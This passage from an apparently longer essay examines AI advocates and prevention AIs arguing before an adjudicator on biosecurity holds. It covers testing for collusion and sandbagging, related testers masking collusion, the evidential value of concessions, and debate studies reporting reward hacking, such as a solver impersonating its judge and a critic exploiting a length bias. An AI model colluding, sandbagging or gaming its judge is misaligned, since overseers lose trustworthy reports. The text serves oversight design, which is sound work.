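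A pass means even less if the two systems had little to gain from restraint during the test. Suppose the agency pays both systems a bonus for closing cases quickly in service, but not during the test. Both may contest every practice case, then hold back again in service. If the office thinks there is a 20% chance that the pair colludes in service, and the test would catch such a pair 95% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 1%. If the test would catch the pair only 10% of the time because the bonus was missing, a pass lowers it only to about 18%. The test should therefore include the same bonus as service, then increase it for both systems in steps. A pair that starts to hold back at twice the usual bonus would pass an ordinary test, but its margin of safety is small.

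### When the testing AI is related to the pair

The office will probably use AI systems to play the unfamiliar opponent, reword messages and score hundreds of filings. If one of these systems comes from the same model family as the pair, it can hide collusion. For example, a replacement opponent from that family might hold back just as the usual one does, giving the advocate no reason to behave differently.

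The listening test has a similar weakness, because its outsider is a copy of the partner's model. If both systems learned a code in training, the copy would react to it too and the gap would shrink. Denamganaï suggests also using an outsider from another provider. If the gap is larger with that outsider, the code is probably in the shared weights.

A related tester can sometimes help. In a test by Nakamura and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini read the private messages of GPT-5.4 mini agents that had instructions to collude, then posted its findings to the whole team. The colluders' average advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4. But those agents discussed their plans in plain words. An advocate that held back would leave arguments out of its filings, which a related model is less likely to notice.

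The office should therefore run each test with tools from at least two developers that built neither the prevention AI nor the advocate. It should also have people score a random third of the filings without knowing which opponent the advocate faced. If their scores differ more between opponents than the AI scorer's do, the office should discard the AI scores and have people score the remaining filings.

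## What the adjudicator can infer from the exchange

The tests give the adjudicator an estimate of how often the advocate lets a flaw through. But in an ordinary case, the adjudicator sees only the request and the advocate's filing. If the advocate concedes, the adjudicator has to decide how much reassurance to take from that.

### What a concession is worth

In the DNA example, 200 of the 1,000 requests are flawed, so a request has a 20% chance of being flawed before the advocate files anything. Suppose the advocate concedes 90% of the 800 sound requests, or 720. If it misses 20% of flaws, as the candidate did on the general collection, it also concedes 40 flawed requests, and the chance that a conceded request is flawed is 40 out of 760, or about 5%. If it misses 60%, as the candidate did on the prevention AI's own errors, it concedes 120 flawed requests, and the chance rises to 120 out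 of 840, or about 14%.

The same counts give the value of an objection:

| Advocate | Chance of a flaw after a concession | Chance of a flaw after an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 20% of flaws, concedes 90% of sound requests | 5% (40 of 760) | 67% (160 of 240) |
| Misses 60% of flaws, concedes 90% of sound requests | 14% (120 of 840) | 50% (80 of 160) |
| Always objects | It never concedes | 20% (200 of 1,000) |
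| Always concedes | 20% (200 of 1,000) | It never objects |

The miss rate here counts every flaw the filing leaves out, so the calculation is the same whether the cause is a blind spot, sandbagging or collusion. The 20% already reflects the prevention AI's judgement, because the docket contains only requests it chose to file. An adjudicator who feels reassured that both systems agree is therefore counting that judgement twice.

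An average can also hide the worst cases. Suppose half of all requests with a new definition of a threat are flawed, and the advocate misses 80% of those flaws and concedes 90% of the sound requests. Out of 100 such requests, it concedes 40 flawed ones and 45 sound ones, so 47% of the requests it concedes are flawed.

The prevention side can fairly argue that opposition also does harm. If every objection delays a measure by three days, an advocate that always objects adds 2,400 days a year in which laboratories that should have been suspended can still order DNA. Even the advocate that objects to only 80 sound requests adds 240 days, and someone planning an attack may need only one delivery. An adjudicator who has read hundreds of empty objections will probably also read the next one less carefully, even if it is right.

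A 14% chance of a flaw also favours the prevention side. Sound requests outnumber flawed ones by six to one, so approval is the better choice unless a wrongful suspension does more than six times the harm of a wrongful refusal. A weak concession is therefore seldom a good reason to refuse a request outright, but it is a better reason to approve something shorter or narrower than the agency asked for.

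### When an opponent helps the judge

Experiments with human judges suggest that people judge claims more accurately after hearing two sides than after hearing one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, two GPT-4o debaters argued opposite sides and the judge could question both. In another 448, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for a side chosen at random. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two debaters, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser. The paper's conference abstract reports a 4–10% advantage for debate across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

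When the advocate concedes, a two-sided hearing becomes close to the single-adviser sessions. When the adviser in those sessions argued for a judge's mistaken belief, the judge corrected it in only 19% of 90 sessions. An adjudicator who already finds a flawed request convincing may be about as unlikely to notice the flaw after the advocate concedes. But the study also supports the prevention side's worry about bad objections. When a single adviser wrongly attacked a correct belief, judges kept that belief in only 49% of 140 sessions, so the prevention AI needs a chance to answer the advocate's objections.

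*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on unfamiliar scientific topics such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Its five experiments involved 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. A debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% to 48.8%). Guessing would have been right half the time, so these judges were still unreliable after the debate.

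Debate helped AI judges less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after a debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. An agency that uses an AI system to screen filings for the adjudicator can't assume that the advocate's arguments will help the system as they would help a person.

Both studies used claims with a known answer, and the two debaters always disagreed. A liberty advocate, however, is free to concede, as was the critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In that experiment, one model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the answer was right. In three of five model pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than with the proposer alone,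 on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. Judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no significant difference.

In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statement as a claim to check. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts reviewed when it heard only the proposer, but in 16–31% when a critic also took part. It had begun summarising the critic's opinion instead. A human adjudicator could fall into the same habit, so each ruling should record what the adjudicator checked independently, such as a biologist's answer about the harmless relatives.

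When the critic made a mistake, it was usually by endorsing a wrong answer rather than inventing an objection, which is another reason to trust a concession less than it seems to deserve. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, the judges reached the same verdict with or without further rebuttals 94–99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, on tasks whose answers a program can verify, so it remains unclear whether any of this holds for less clear-cut questions.

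Training can change what a concession or an objection means. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model as both solver and critic on mathematics problems, with rewards that depended on a weaker AI judge's verdict. Without a critic, the solver learned to win with wrong answers, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one.

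The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every case because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but made the critiques somewhat less clear. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. The critic also conceded often early in training but rarely later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions.

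A liberty advocate scored only on verdicts already has a reason to contest sound requests, so it would presumably contest nearly every request. The adjudicator could then infer a lot from its rare concessions but very little from its objections.

### How an advocate can start right and give way

Language models often abandon correct answers after reading someone else's. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) put three small models in groups of three to answer questions, read one another's reasoning and answer again. The models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other model in the group agreed with them, and an advocate facing only a prevention AI is in that position whenever it disagrees. Telling the models that they would score points only for correct answers did not solve the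 problem. These models were older and weaker than a likely advocate, and they were instructed to treat the others' reasoning as advice.

An experiment in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) comes closer to a two-party hearing. The researchers gave a model a correct answer as its supposed starting position, then showed it a wrong answer from a single peer. The model adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when the peer only stated it, 78% when the peer added invalid or irrelevant reasoning, and 87% when the peer gave mistaken reasoning specific to the question. On almost half of the 500 questions, the model had not originally given the assigned answer, so it may have had little reason to defend it. Even so, the bare statement produced most of the effect. Showing the advocate the prevention AI's conclusion but not its argument would therefore probably leave much of the pressure in place.

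A model may also agree with others publicly while keeping a different answer in private. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, gave each agent in a team some of the clues to a problem. In every round, they compared what an agent told the team with its answer to a separate query that nobody else would see. Agents withheld disagreement less often when their instructions stressed honesty and more often when they stressed cohesion. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, withheld disagreement less often than the others. But their private answers moved to the majority more readily, and they tended to share only the evidence for their own answer. The researchers caution that a private answer isn't proof of what a model believes.

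Their mathematical model is a warning to any agency that lets several advocates confer. Let *c* be the rate at which an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and *a* the rate at which it then adopts that answer in private. Let *γ* be the rate at which agents who see dissent change from wrong to right, minus the rate at which they change from right to wrong. When nearly everyone is wrong, the correct minority is multiplied in each round by:

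1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

The minority grows only if *c*, the share of the time that agents withhold dissent, is below *γ* / (*γ* + *a*). If *a* is 0.3 and *γ* is 0.2, for example, the threshold is 40%. The minority then grows by 5% a round when agents withhold dissent 30% of the time, and shrinks by 5% when they withhold it half the time. This threshold doesn't exist when an agent sees only one counterpart, so the formula doesn't describe a single advocate facing a prevention AI.

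*Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for withheld disagreement in models' internal activity and found that agents that had given in to a majority still represented the premise behind their original answer. An advocate that concedes may likewise retain the fact that would have supported an objection. Most adjudicators cannot inspect a model's internals, but they can require the advocate to write down its view before anything pushes it towards agreement.

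### The order of the hearing

The following order protects the advocate's first analysis and still lets both sides correct their mistakes.

1. The advocate receives the evidence without the request. It writes down how it would define the threat, which measure it would support (if any) and how confident it is. The adjudicator's office locks this filing so that nobody can change it.
2. The advocate receives the request and the prevention AI's argument, then files its objections or concedes.
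3. Each side replies once, and both file at the same time. A word limit applies to the argument but not to the evidence attached.
4. The advocate gives its final position. It lists every change since its first filing and the document that caused it.
5. If the adjudicator is a panel, the members vote separately and record their confidence before they discuss the case.

The definition in the first filing matters most. The adjudicator can compare it with the definition in the request and see whether it is narrower, even if the advocate never mentions it again.

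One round of replies should be enough for an adjudicator who can check the main claims. When Kenton and colleagues used a judge of normal strength, an extra rebuttal gave no advantage. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning, the critic began inventing quotations, and giving the solver a rebuttal kept the judge more accurate. An adjudicator without access to a biologist may therefore need a second round.

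The reason for taking separate votes comes from 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues. When they combined people's separate votes and weighted each by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the human judges after a debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion, 62.2% after). In panels of three copies of one AI model, 26% of judges in a correct minority gave up their answer, while 18% of those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. In panels of different models, judges in a mistaken minority changed their answers more often than those in a correct minority.

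Recording changes of position makes a concession more informative. Suppose the advocate that misses 60% of flaws behaves as follows over the year:

| Advocate's position | Flawed requests | Sound requests | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never objected | 90 | 600 | 13% |
| Objected, then withdrew | 30 | 120 | 20% |
| Objected to the end | 80 | 80 | 50% |

An adjudicator who sees only final positions has to combine the top two rows, which gives a 14% chance of a flaw. With the full record, the adjudicator can tell when an objection was withdrawn, and in those cases the chance of a flaw is still 20%, as it was before the hearing.

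The advocate's reason for withdrawing an objection matters even more. The advocate is right to concede if the prevention AI has produced a laboratory test that settles the point. But if the prevention AI has only restated its claim more confidently, the adjudicator should treat the objection as still standing and have somebody check it.

An advocate could avoid suspicious withdrawals by saying very little in its first filing. The testing office can discourage this by scoring that filing separately on planted flaws. The procedure also gives the adjudicator an extra document to read in every case. On routine requests, the office could flag differences between the first filing and the final position, and the rest could go unread unless a question arises.

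### Responding to suspicious agreement

Most concessions are correct, and investigating all 840 would take more people than the agency is likely to have. An adjudicator has reason to be suspicious when the advocate:

- concedes a request that uses a new definition or asks for an unusually long or broad restriction;
- withdraws an objection without new evidence;
- repeats the request's wording instead of giving its own analysis;
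- ignores a point that the laboratory or a member of the panel has raised.

The adjudicator should start with the test record, which takes only minutes to read. It shows how often the advocate misses this type of flaw, whether the tests covered the current versions of both systems, and how the advocate did when the testers swapped sides or changed its opponent. Suppose an advocate barely met the model requirement, missing 25% of flaws and objecting wrongly to 20% of sound requests. It would concede 50 of 200 flawed requests and 640 of 800 sound ones, so a request it conceded would have about a 7% chance of being flawed. If the record is current and the result for this type of flaw is that good, the adjudicator can usually accept the concession and rule.

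If the record is out of date or contains too little about the type of flaw in question, the adjudicator calls a second advocate or human counsel, who receives the evidence and the request but isn't told that the first advocate conceded. Suppose the first advocate conceded 840 requests, of which 120 (14%) were flawed. Suppose also that an unrelated second advocate would catch 84 of the 120 flaws and concede 648 of the 720 sound requests. If it concedes too, the chance of a flaw falls to about 5% (36 of 684). If it objects, the chance rises to 54% (84 of 156). If a second advocate closely related to the first would catch only 36 of the flaws and concede 700 of the sound requests, its concession would lower the chance only to about 11% (84 of 784).

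If the adjudicator shows the first advocate a new objection and the advocate agrees with it, that agreement adds little evidence that the objection is right, because the advocate may have switched to following whoever raised it. Hearing someone else object may still help the first advocate argue better. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites research in which a single correct dissenter sharply reduced how often agents gave in.

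Human counsel is the better choice for a new definition because counsel can telephone the laboratory. If one concession in ten looks suspicious and counsel needs two working days for each, the 84 suspicious cases a year would take 168 days, which is less than one full-time post. Counsel should also examine a few concessions picked at random, in case the advocate has learned to avoid the usual warning signs.

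While the review is under way, the adjudicator grants only what the immediate danger requires. The agency might place a 14-day hold on orders that contain the flagged sequence, instead of suspending all the laboratory's orders for six months. This would stop the order that caused the alarm and let the laboratory continue its other work. The hold ends automatically, and the agency cannot renew it on the same evidence unless the review has finished. This prevents the agency from using repeated 14-day holds to get a six-month suspension.

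The prevention side might reply that someone with harmful intentions could get around a narrow hold by splitting an order or using a different sequence. If the agency has specific evidence of this, the adjudicator can widen the hold to cover related sequences, or have a person check every order from the laboratory before it ships. A general possibility of evasion isn't enough, because it would justify a full suspension in every case.

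### When there is no time

Suppose a suspicious order will ship in two hours, which is too soon for human counsel, but the advocate can file within minutes. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, one independent critique provided most of the benefit of a debate, so the shortest acceptable hearing is a request, one filing from the advocate and a decision. The advocate should still write its analysis of the evidence before it sees the request.

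The adjudicator doesn't have to rely on the advocate's agreement in such a case. If 80% of requests are sound, approving a hold is the better choice even without hearing any opposition, unless a wrongful hold does more than four times the harm of a wrongful refusal. A three-day hold on one shipment will usually pass that test, while a six-month suspension may not. So the adjudicator can approve the short hold whether or not the advocate concedes, and use the advocate's filing to decide whether to narrow it. If the advocate points out that the laboratory is making a vaccine patients need that week, the adjudicator could let the shipment travel under guard to a secure store instead of stopping it.

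An emergency ruling should last only as long as it takes to arrange a full hearing, for example 72 hours. If the agency hasn't filed a complete request by then, the hold lapses and the order ships. Neither the ruling nor the advocate's concession should count as a precedent for the definition of a threat, since nobody has had time to examine it properly.

Agencies will be tempted to call ordinary requests urgent because urgent ones face less opposition. The adjudicator's office can publish the number of emergency requests and how many succeed at the full hearing. If 80% of ordinary requests succeed but only 50% of emergency ones do, the agency is probably using the emergency route for its weaker cases, and the adjudicator should require more evidence before granting the next hold.
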